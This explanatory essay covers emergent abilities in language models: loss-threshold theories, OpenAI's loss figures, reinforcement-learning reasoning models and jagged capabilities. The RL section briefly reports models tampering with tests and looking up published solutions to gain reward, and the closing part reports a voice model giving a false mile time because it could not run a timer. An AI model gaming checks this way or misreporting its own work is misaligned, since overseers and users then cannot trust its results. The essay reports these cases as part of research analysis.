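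Michaud and colleagues first checked the idea on an artificial task made of many small logic problems, some much more frequent than others. Networks learned each problem abruptly, but the average loss across all the problems followed a power law. They then measured the loss on individual tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. Some tokens went from badly to well predicted within a narrow range of sizes. They also grouped tokens that would push a model's parameters in similar directions and found clusters that looked like skills, such as continuing a numbered list or breaking lines at a fixed width.

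Other tokens improved gradually, which Michaud and colleagues attribute to their depending on several skills at once. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a gradual curve then counts as a sum of abrupt ones. The exponent they measured for Pythia, about 0.08, is also far smaller than the one in the example above. At that value, a model would need thousands of times as many skills to halve its removable loss.

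If the theory is roughly right, it explains much of the surprise that Wei and colleagues reported. Skills arrive in an order that depends on how often they help predict text, which has little to do with how much people care about them. A skill for finding flaws in software may help predict very few tokens and still matter a great deal. In principle, a researcher could estimate when a skill will arrive by counting how often it would help predict the training text, but the researcher would first have to know what the skill is, and no one has a list of the skills a model might learn.

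### Tasks that need several skills at once

Reasoning problems usually require several skills, and a model can solve a problem only when it has learned all the skills involved. In the example above, a model can't solve a task that needs skills 20, 300 and 5,000 until it has learned 5,000 skills. As the model goes from 4,000 to 5,000 skills, it becomes able to solve the task, though the removable loss falls only from 0.00025 to 0.0002.

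Okawa, Lubana and colleagues observed this in image generators (*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, 2023). They trained models on artificial pictures of objects with some combinations of properties such as shape, colour and size, then asked for other combinations. The models got better at each property gradually, but success on new combinations came late and rose steeply, because the success rate for a combination is roughly the product of the rates for its properties. With three properties, a 50% success rate on each gives 12.5% for the combination, while 90% on each gives 73%. Combinations of rarer properties took much longer to learn.

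The arithmetic is the same as for p^L, with different skills in place of repeated steps. Testing each skill separately would have shown steady progress while the combined test showed almost none. But the tester has to know which skills the task needs, which is easy for "small blue triangle" but may not be for a proof in an unfamiliar part of mathematics.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) ask how a language model could combine skills in ways that never appeared in its training text. With 1,000 skills, there are more than eight trillion ways to choose five, so no training text can contain them all. They assume that each piece of text requires a few randomly chosen skills, and that a model that fails to understand a piece will mispredict something in it. A model with low loss therefore misunderstands few pieces. Because the skills are mixed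 at random, its failures can't be concentrated on many particular skills or combinations. Competence at combinations then improves at about the same rate as competence at single skills. In their calculation, if scaling up a model halves its excess loss, the larger model is as competent at combinations of 2k skills as the smaller one was at combinations of k skills.

This would explain how reasoning can emerge from text prediction without anyone training for it. But much of the argument depends on random mixing, and real text is not mixed that way. Contract law and probability theory, for example, seldom appear in the same paragraph. Okawa's finding of slow progress on rare combinations also suggests that the theory is too optimistic, at least for image generators.

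### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's loss predicts its abilities better than its size does. They trained more than 30 language models of different sizes on different amounts of the same data and tested them many times during training. All the models had the same design and the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Models with equal loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained for longer or large and trained for less time.

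Scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), a Chinese counterpart and the word problems of GSM8K stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. Du and colleagues rescored the multiple-choice tests with continuous measures, including the Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the Stanford work. The scores still stayed flat until the loss reached the same level.

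This is strong evidence that scoring cannot explain every case. However, Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a sudden jump. Scores improve steadily as the loss falls below 2.2, so a tester who had noticed the first small gains could have tracked the later ones. It is also unclear which ability models with a loss above 2.2 lacked. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must know the subject and match its answer to the right letter. A model that lacked only the second skill would appear to know none of the 57 subjects.

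In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) give another explanation for the flat stretch. They sorted the questions in several benchmarks by difficulty and compared dozens of models using a variant of the Brier score. As models grew, they at first improved on the easy questions and got worse on the hard ones, and the two changes cancelled out. For example, if the average probability of the right answer rises from 30% to 35% on the easy half of a test and falls from 22% to 17% on the hard half, the overall average stays at 26%. In the study, performance on the easy questions then declined too, and the overall score began to climb only when it recovered.

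### OpenAI's loss figures

The models of Du and colleagues were small by commercial standards. Figures OpenAI published in November 2026, to support a proposal for shared limits on development, extend the comparison to some of the largest models in existence. Pachocki places GPT-4 at about 0.91, between GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and the model that began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. GPT-4 could use a chain of thought productively, which gave OpenAI the idea of training reasoning models. The abilities Pachocki calls transformative, in cybersecurity as well as mathematics, appeared below 0.8.

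These differences look small because the loss is an average over single tokens. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gives the right token a geometric average probability of about 37%, while 0.91 means about 40% and 0.76 about 47%. Over a passage of 100 tokens the gaps multiply, so the model at 0.76 would give the actual passage a probability about three million times as high as GPT-4 would, and ten billion times as high as GPT-3.5 would. A change in the second decimal place can therefore matter a great deal for long pieces of work, though these ratios don't translate directly into ability, since a passage usually has many acceptable continuations and the loss counts only one of them.

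Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put it more sharply in a comment that thezvi reproduces: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". We would expect this from the quantization model, because the loss indicates roughly how many skills a model has but not which one it will learn next.

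The figures also show the loss falling faster since early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, plotted by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also plotted.

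A scaling law would have suggested a slowdown, because if a company's computation grows by the same factor every year, its loss falls by less each year. Something must have changed, such as the growth rate of computation, the training method or the data. Pachocki attributes most of the speed-up to long-term research and investment in computation, and a smaller part to AI systems that automate the work, though these have already helped design the most recent models.

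At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, in five or six months. At the old rate, it would take about three years. The new rate is based on less than a year of releases, and neither rate can continue indefinitely because the loss has a floor. OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is. If it were 0.6, the step from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed almost half of what GPT-4 had left to learn, and if it were 0.3, about a quarter.

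### Objections to the figures

OpenAI inferred the thresholds after seeing the results. It had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the results came when it switched to the model at 0.76. Such a switch can only show that a threshold lies somewhere between the two models. If OpenAI had trained several models in between, it might have found a gradual rise in the number of problems solved. The same doubt applies to GPT-3's arithmetic, because there was no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

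thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but questions the causal story. Loss and mathematical ability have both improved over time, as has nearly everything else about the models, so the two would move together even if one had little to do with the other. Du and colleagues give some reason to think the link is real, because in their experiments a model's loss predicted its scores whatever its size. They held the data, the tokenizer and the design fixed, however, and OpenAI has changed all of these since 2022.

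The data set is also a concern. It consists of code from OpenAI's own codebase, and according to thezvi, OpenAI admits that the amount is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out. Chance errors are probably a smaller problem than the narrowness of the test, because every model is tested on the same passages and a hard one raises the loss of all of them. If a company adds more code like its own to the training data, its models' loss on such code will fall further than their loss on other text. For a related reason, Dwarkesh's *pretraining progress is mostly data* does not compare its models by loss on a fixed data set. The experiment used small models built from the public recipes and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, so their training data differ. Pachocki concedes part of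 this, calling code a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on.

The change of tokenizer could also distort the curve. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another, with about twice as large a vocabulary, from GPT-4o on. A larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. If a model's total loss on a passage is 250 units, its average loss per token is 1.00 when the passage is cut into 250 tokens and 1.04 when it is cut into 240, although the model has predicted the passage equally well. A shift of that size would be several times larger than the published difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If OpenAI did not correct for the change of tokenizer, GPT-4o was a better predictor than the graph suggests, the loss was falling faster before 2026 than METR's first line implies, and the factor of seven is somewhat too high.

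Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested a simple remedy, which is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text. That number doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so different laboratories can compare their results. For now, Microsoft has avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

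The most serious objection concerns the flat part of the curve, from 2023 to late 2025, when reasoning improved enormously. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. The second stage, reinforcement learning, leaves it unchanged. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan compared the losses with Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capability index:

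| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four but scored below both reasoning models. The pattern is milder in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Pachocki also lists this weakness, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without changing their perplexity. New abilities could still come from falling loss if GPT-4 already had most of what reasoning models needed and further training drew it out. The figures fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because a loss of 0.91 is consistent both with the ability already being there and with reinforcement learning adding it later.

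## How chain of thought and reinforcement learning produced reasoning models

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but o1 and o3 were far better at reasoning. They wrote long chains of thought before answering, and OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train them to write useful ones.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. It passes the text so far through a stack of layers, produces one token, adds it to the text and starts again. If a user asks for 47 × 86 and the model has to answer at once, it must do nearly the whole multiplication in one pass to get the first digits of 4,042 right. If it first writes that 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, it computes each product in separate passes and then only has to add the two numbers. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, but in the second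 it does more computation and can store intermediate results in the text.

Each step is also another chance to make a mistake, so working in steps helps only if each step is much easier than solving the whole problem at once. Suppose a model gets a problem right 5% of the time when it answers directly. If it splits the problem into ten steps and gets each one right 95% of the time, it succeeds 60% of the time. At 70% per step, it succeeds only 3% of the time and would do better to answer directly. This may be why chain-of-thought prompting did not help the smaller models that Wei and colleagues tested.

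The gain from working step by step does not appear in the loss, which measures how well a model predicts existing text. If a web page gives the answer to 47 × 86 without any working, the model can't add the working, and its loss depends on the probability it gives 4,042 immediately. A prompt that asks for steps changes no parameters, so it can't change the loss either. Reinforcement learning does change the parameters, but it rewards right answers rather than better predictions of other people's text. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes computation used in pretraining, which improves predictions, from computation used while answering, which improves decisions.

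### How reinforcement learning on checkable answers works

OpenAI has not published its training method in detail, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a base model that had only learned to predict text and produced a reasoning model called R1-Zero without showing it any human examples of reasoning.

Each training step began with 32 questions with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 attempts at each, choosing tokens partly at random so that the attempts differed. A program then compared each final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, ran the code against tests. Nobody graded the reasoning, although the model also earned a reward for keeping it separate from the answer.

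The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the other 15 at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make every token in the right attempts a little more probable and every token in the wrong ones a little less, and it limits how far one update can go. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or more than five million attempts.

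The algorithm doesn't identify which part of an attempt made it succeed, so it also reinforces any useless detours in a successful one. But over many attempts, helpful habits, such as checking a result, appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so the model uses them more and more.

If a model's attempts at a problem all fail or all succeed, no attempt scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on the company's first in-house reasoning model, describes filtering out such problems. The model first makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the system drops the problem if fewer than 5% or more than 80% succeed. The system then collects 128 attempts at each remaining problem and trains only on problems with a success rate between 10% and 80%. This kind of training therefore mostly improves the model on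 problems it can already solve some of the time, which is why researchers disagree about whether it teaches anything new.

Reinforcement learning also rewards cheating that passes the check. In its programming exercises, Microsoft caught models searching the web or the project's history for the published solution and tampering with the tests. The company had to prevent this because otherwise the model's rewards would have gone up without any improvement in its programming.

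### o1 and the jump from GPT-4o

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high school students, GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems. An early version of o1, called o1-preview, solved 45%, and o1 solved 74%, which looked like a jump to users.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) also plots o1's AIME accuracy against the computation used for reinforcement learning and, in a second chart, against the computation used while answering. Both curves rise smoothly. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each roughly equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation by the same factor. If tripling the computation raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, going from 60% to 70% takes about another tripling.

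More attempts at test time also help. OpenAI had o1 answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score to 83%. Choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9% to 13%, because a majority vote can't help much when most of the answers are wrong. In programming, a version of o1 with extra training scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems with 50 submissions allowed per problem, and 362, enough for a gold medal, with 10,000.

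o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam, but human testers did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for some ordinary writing tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports that o1 makes far fewer mistakes when its training examples included similar sequences of steps.

OpenAI continued along the same curve with o3, released in April 2025. It reported using ten times as much computation as before for both reinforcement learning and reasoning at test time, and still seeing clear gains (OpenAI, 2025). In the same announcement, it called o3 and the smaller o4-mini a "step change" in what ChatGPT can do. Progress along a curve and a step change may both be fair descriptions, since a tenfold increase in computation can produce a large difference between two products even if the curve connecting them is smooth.

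### o3 and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles

The most dramatic result came in December 2024, when OpenAI let ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, test a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. Language models' scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024.

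ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the o3 preview scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles kept off the public web, with 6 attempts at each puzzle and a cost of about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 per puzzle. Paying a person cost about $5 per puzzle. The larger run solved about 12 more puzzles than the smaller one, at an extra cost of roughly $38,000 each.

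These prices are estimates because OpenAI never sold the preview. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 on a separate set of 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. ARC Prize has since recalculated its costs twice, using the prices of later OpenAI models.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, called o3's result a "step-function increase" and wrote of earlier models: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." In his account, a language model stores millions of small programs and retrieves the one that fits the prompt, which fails when a puzzle needs a new combination of programs. He says o3 can build that combination while it answers, by searching through possible chains of thought, and he guessed that a second model scores the candidates. The Alignment Forum primer describes o1 as a model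 that has learned to search by writing its chain of thought, without an explicit search algorithm. Both accounts attribute the extra ability to computation at test time.

Chollet was right that making GPT-4 larger would not have produced this score. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o1 but scored below it on the capability index that Kaplan used. But several results fall between those of GPT-4o and the o3 preview, the gap that "step function" describes. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), systems that write a single chain of thought reach at most about 30%. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered too few puzzles for a reliable score.

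OpenAI tuned the released o3 for use as a product, gave it less computation at test time than the preview and did not train it directly on ARC puzzles, whereas the preview had trained on 75% of the public training set. Nobody has published a test that separates the effects of these differences, so we don't know how much of the preview's 75.7% score came from practice on similar puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025, the released o3 stayed below 3% at both settings. By the time of the preview, an ensemble of low-compute programs from a public competition could score 81% on a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so a high score there was not proof of a new kind of reasoning.

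### DeepSeek-R1 and the "aha moment"

DeepSeek published its results in January 2025, four months after o1. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, slightly above the score OpenAI had reported for a single attempt by o1. Its answers also became much longer. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, accuracy on the easy levels soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

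DeepSeek's paper is best known for an "aha moment". Partway through an algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began to re-examine its work, which nobody had shown it how to do. DeepSeek presents the episode as evidence that reinforcement learning can lead a model to develop advanced strategies by itself.

DeepSeek's researchers counted how often ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", appeared during training. The total rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. But the word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

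At training step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and answer length both jumped, which DeepSeek attributes to the new limit. The spikes in the model's use of the word "wait" came at about the same time. The higher limit may have contributed to them too, since it left more room for the model to recheck its work. Someone who saw only the accuracy curve might have thought the model had suddenly learned something new.

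Several studies then found the same behaviour in models that had never had reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), cites three of them, including *There May Not Be an Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* by Liu and colleagues. Yue and colleagues also sampled a base model 2,048 times on the hardest AIME questions, and found that its correct answers tended to be long and to include reflection on earlier steps. This is not surprising, because base models learn from text such as forum posts and worked solutions, where people often write that they have made a mistake and start again. DeepSeek's figures also suggest that the behaviour was present before reinforcement learning, since a count that rose fivefold was not zero at the start.

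But a base model that sometimes corrects itself is much less useful than one that does so whenever it needs to. Microsoft's report compares weak and strong versions of its model on the same AIME problems. In one problem about placing chips on a grid, the weak version contradicts itself about whether the empty grid counts as a solution and never goes back to check. The strong version tests its general argument on a one-by-one grid and corrects it. Microsoft had pretrained the model on human-written text, tried to remove AI-generated pages, and started reinforcement learning with no examples of chains of thought from reasoning models, so the model probably did not learn to correct itself by copying another AI system.

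### Does reinforcement learning create reasoning or elicit it?

Yue and colleagues turned this into a test. Instead of asking how often a model is right on one attempt, they asked whether it is right at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability P on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k

If the base model can solve a problem once in a few hundred attempts, they reasoned, then the ability was already there, and reinforcement learning only made it easier to draw out. An invented test with two problems shows how the measure works:

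| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Training has almost tripled the score on one attempt, but the base model does much better if it gets 256.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. The base models had no solved examples in their prompts, so these results probably understate what they could do.

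The researchers also checked for lucky guesses, which matter more when a model gets hundreds of tries. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the models solved. The base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The researchers also tested a small model trained on chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation, and it beat its base model at every value of k. So further training can add new reasoning, but the reinforcement learning they studied apparently did not.

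Another piece of their evidence is weaker. They found that the base models would be quite likely to write the trained models' answers, but they tested this on only two AIME problems. They also studied fairly small models after short training runs and acknowledge that much more training might change the result. Their conclusion is about the methods of early 2025.

Pass@k is also a flawed definition of ability, because a language model gives every token some probability above zero and so would eventually write any correct proof by accident. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability as the set of problems it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, that includes every problem with a short enough answer, unless the sampling method rules out improbable tokens. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that 128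 or 1,024 attempts are well within a realistic budget. That is reasonable for mathematics problems with known answers, but one right answer among 1,024 is of little use when nobody can check the answers. On such questions, a model that becomes able to answer correctly on the first attempt has gained an ability that matters.

### Evidence that training can add abilities

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that making small steps more reliable can be enough to create a new ability. By the p^L formula, a model that goes from 30% to 70% success per step goes from 0.24% to 17% on a five-step problem. To test this, they invented four systems of algebra, trained models only on single operations, and then gave them problems with two to five operations. The success rate on these longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual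 steps.

On this account, reinforcement learning elicits single steps and creates the ability to combine them reliably. The boundary between eliciting and creating an ability is still blurry, because whether the ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if it fails all 128 attempts, but a model that succeeds 0.24% of the time would solve the problem at least once in that many attempts about a quarter of the time. With 256 attempts, the chance is nearly half.

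*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) has a clearer case of something new. It turns *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots, into a programming language that no model could have seen. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. As the formula for the advantage predicts, ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt succeeded.

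Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of tests a program passed. The score improved but levelled off after about 100 steps, and fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. Next they used partial credit only as a warm-up before switching back to a reward for complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model solved under 1% of the puzzles. Then its accuracy climbed abruptly to almost 100%. The researchers call this grokking, after the delayed learning that Power and colleagues saw in small networks.

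The training method probably explains part of the long wait. The model made 768 attempts per step. At a success rate of 0.01%, it would produce one complete solution every 13 steps, at 1% about eight per step, and at 50% several hundred per step. Each success makes further successes more likely, but the model has little to learn from until successes become common, so progress looks flat for a long time and then steep. The jump is still real, and a tester who tracked only the rate of complete solutions would have had little warning. The new skill also had limits. In a separate test with simulations of bouncing balls, trained models handled harder and recombined versions of familiar problems but did poorly when a problem needed a new kind of solution.

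More recent work suggests that some of the narrowing Yue and colleagues saw came from too much practice on easy problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), where RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, sorted training problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded. Updates from problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks, while updates from problems the model often solved could lower it. The study also found that some problems the base model had failed to solve became solvable during ordinary training. I would put less weight on that result alone, because a problem the base model solves in 0.3% of attempts has about a 46% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and a better than even chance of being solved in the next 256 without any training.

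*What Outcome RL Buys* (October 2026) adds to the evidence for the other side. It points out that every test limits the number of tokens a model may use, so a higher score can mean that the model has learned to finish in time. It finds that most gains come from finishing and from greater reliability, and that training rarely lets a model solve a new kind of problem. The study counts a problem as new only if the base model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. This can count too many problems as new, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time still fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. But it also leaves out problems that the base model was too slow to finish, which may include some of the hardest.

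A survey from February, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the consensus as a compromise in which reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. This fits the experiments and suggests how both views can be right over a long training run. A problem that is just out of reach at first may be solvable one time in ten after some training, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then make the model more reliable at it.

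### Smooth in computation, sudden on the calendar

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, trained over many thousands of steps, is the best public evidence of what a long training run looks like. Microsoft describes its gains as "log-linear", meaning that each doubling of training raises the score by about the same amount. The model finished with 97% on the 2025 AIME. Microsoft raised the maximum answer length in stages, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000.

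The run's headline curves average each score with its neighbours, which hides small jumps. A fuller chart of the mathematics and science training shows sudden collapses, which Microsoft traces to tiny numerical differences between the software that trained the model and the software that generated its answers. After a collapse, the team trained a fresh copy of the base model on about a million successful chains of thought from the earlier run and continued from there. Progress was smooth partly because of these repairs.

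Smooth progress of this kind can still be very fast, because reinforcement learning started out cheap. DeepSeek puts the computing cost of training R1-Zero at about $202,000, not counting the base model. If a company started with a run of that size and a score of 15%, and each tenfold increase in computation added 20 percentage points, three increases would raise the score to 75% and the cost to about $200 million. A rich company could do that in a year or two, and its customers would see a model that fails most of the exam replaced by one that passes it. The next tenfold increase would bring the cost to about $2 billion, so progress would then slow down, even if each tenfold increase still added 20 points.

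The curve can also be drawn only after somebody has found the method. In August 2024, nobody outside OpenAI could have plotted o1's results, because none had been published, and the trend in loss did not predict them. Researchers inside the company had several data points and could reasonably have forecast the next one. Four months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek had a method that worked about as well on the AIME and had published enough detail for others to copy it.

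## Why reasoning improves unevenly across domains

By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 7.8% on simple puzzle games that untrained people can finish, a result that puzzled the company.

Researchers describe such uneven abilities as jagged. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues popularised the word in 2023, after an experiment with consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on a range of tasks, but it made them more likely to get the wrong answer on another task that looked about as hard. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the term "jagged intelligence" to describe models that solve very hard problems but fail trivial ones.

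Models have improved at reasoning faster in some domains than in others, which suggests that reasoning is not a single ability. There are several competing explanations for this unevenness.

### Tasks a computer can check and repeat

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, so it works best where a program can tell right answers from wrong ones. Karpathy thinks this explains much of the unevenness, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. A program can check mathematical answers or run tests on code millions of times, but nobody has a reliable automatic score for a consultant's memo. In 2025 there were rumours that OpenAI had built a "universal verifier" that would extend this kind of training to every field, but no such product had appeared by spring 2026.

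Karpathy also thinks people misunderstand each other about AI because they use different products. Someone who tries ChatGPT's free voice mode sees silly mistakes, while someone who pays for a coding agent sees it reorganise a whole codebase in an hour. The two products run on different models, so this contrast is poor evidence that any one model's abilities are uneven.

Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, adds a second condition, that developers must be able to reproduce the task in training. A simulated robot can learn to walk because the floor doesn't move and is easy to simulate. The robotics company Figure collected years' worth of simulated practice in a few hours, and its real robot then walked without any adjustment. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way, because a small error in the simulated forces between hand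 and hammer can teach the robot a technique that fails on a real nail.

Lee groups programming and mathematics with walking, as skills that can be both simulated and checked. A Python program behaves in training as it does anywhere else, and a computer can verify a proof written in the language Lean. Most office work involves other people, whom nobody can simulate well, even when the result is easy to check. A company can easily tell whether a customer signed a contract, but it cannot replay the same sales call a million times with small variations. Lee therefore doubts that AI will disrupt most other professions in 2027 or 2028.

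### Missing training examples

A model can also fail at an easy task because its training data contained almost nothing like it. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows this with the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote a million random puzzles and their solutions as strings of symbols, then trained a small language model to predict the next symbol. The model solved 99.9% of new random puzzles. It can't have memorised them, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible starting positions.

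Bhatia then gave it a board one move away from the solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It did the same on a board already solved. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training puzzles would most likely include none. The model had still passed through easy positions a million times, since every solution includes a board one move from finished. But those positions came up only at the end of a list of moves, and probably never as a starting grid. A person who had learned to finish the puzzle would see that an easy starting grid is the same as a position near the end of a solution.

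Bhatia's model is tiny, and commercial models train on far more varied text, so the experiment can't show how often commercial models fail for this reason. It does show that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model.

More text and larger models may not fill every gap. In genomics, a model with 200 million parameters outperformed one nearly 200 times larger, according to R&D World's summary of Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026.

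### Cues that override the question

In February 2026, a question spread online that asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but when the company Opper asked 53 models once each, 42 recommended walking. In a later preprint, Yubo Li and colleagues investigated why. In the six open models they tested, the short distance influenced the answer between 8.7 and 38 times as much as the goal of washing the car.

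IBM's commentary on the episode blamed both the ambiguity of the question and the models' reasoning. The point about ambiguity has some merit, because few people would ask such a question except as a trick. One run per model is also a crude test, since a model that answers correctly 40% of the time will usually fail it.

But the same weakness appears in ordinary requests. ShellBench, a new benchmark from the OpenClaw Foundation, the University of California, Berkeley and others, tests AI agents on personal tasks using simulated emails, calendars, receipts and chats. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school in 79.5% of cases. As with the car wash, the agents followed the request but missed a requirement it didn't state. The test used models from autumn 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's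 Claude Fable 5.2.

### Eyes, clocks and memory

Some failures that look like bad reasoning come from other parts of the system. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad with 35 of 42 points. But on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model in the 2026 AI Index was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Reading a clock from a picture depends on vision as well as reasoning. Developers have since replaced the models in that comparison, so the score is weak evidence about current ones.

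A missing tool can have the same effect. ChatGPT's voice mode once gave a time of 10 minutes and 12 seconds for a mile run, even though the user had stopped the timing after a few seconds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the voice model could not start a timer. More reasoning ability would not have given it a timer, although a better model might have reported that it lacked one.

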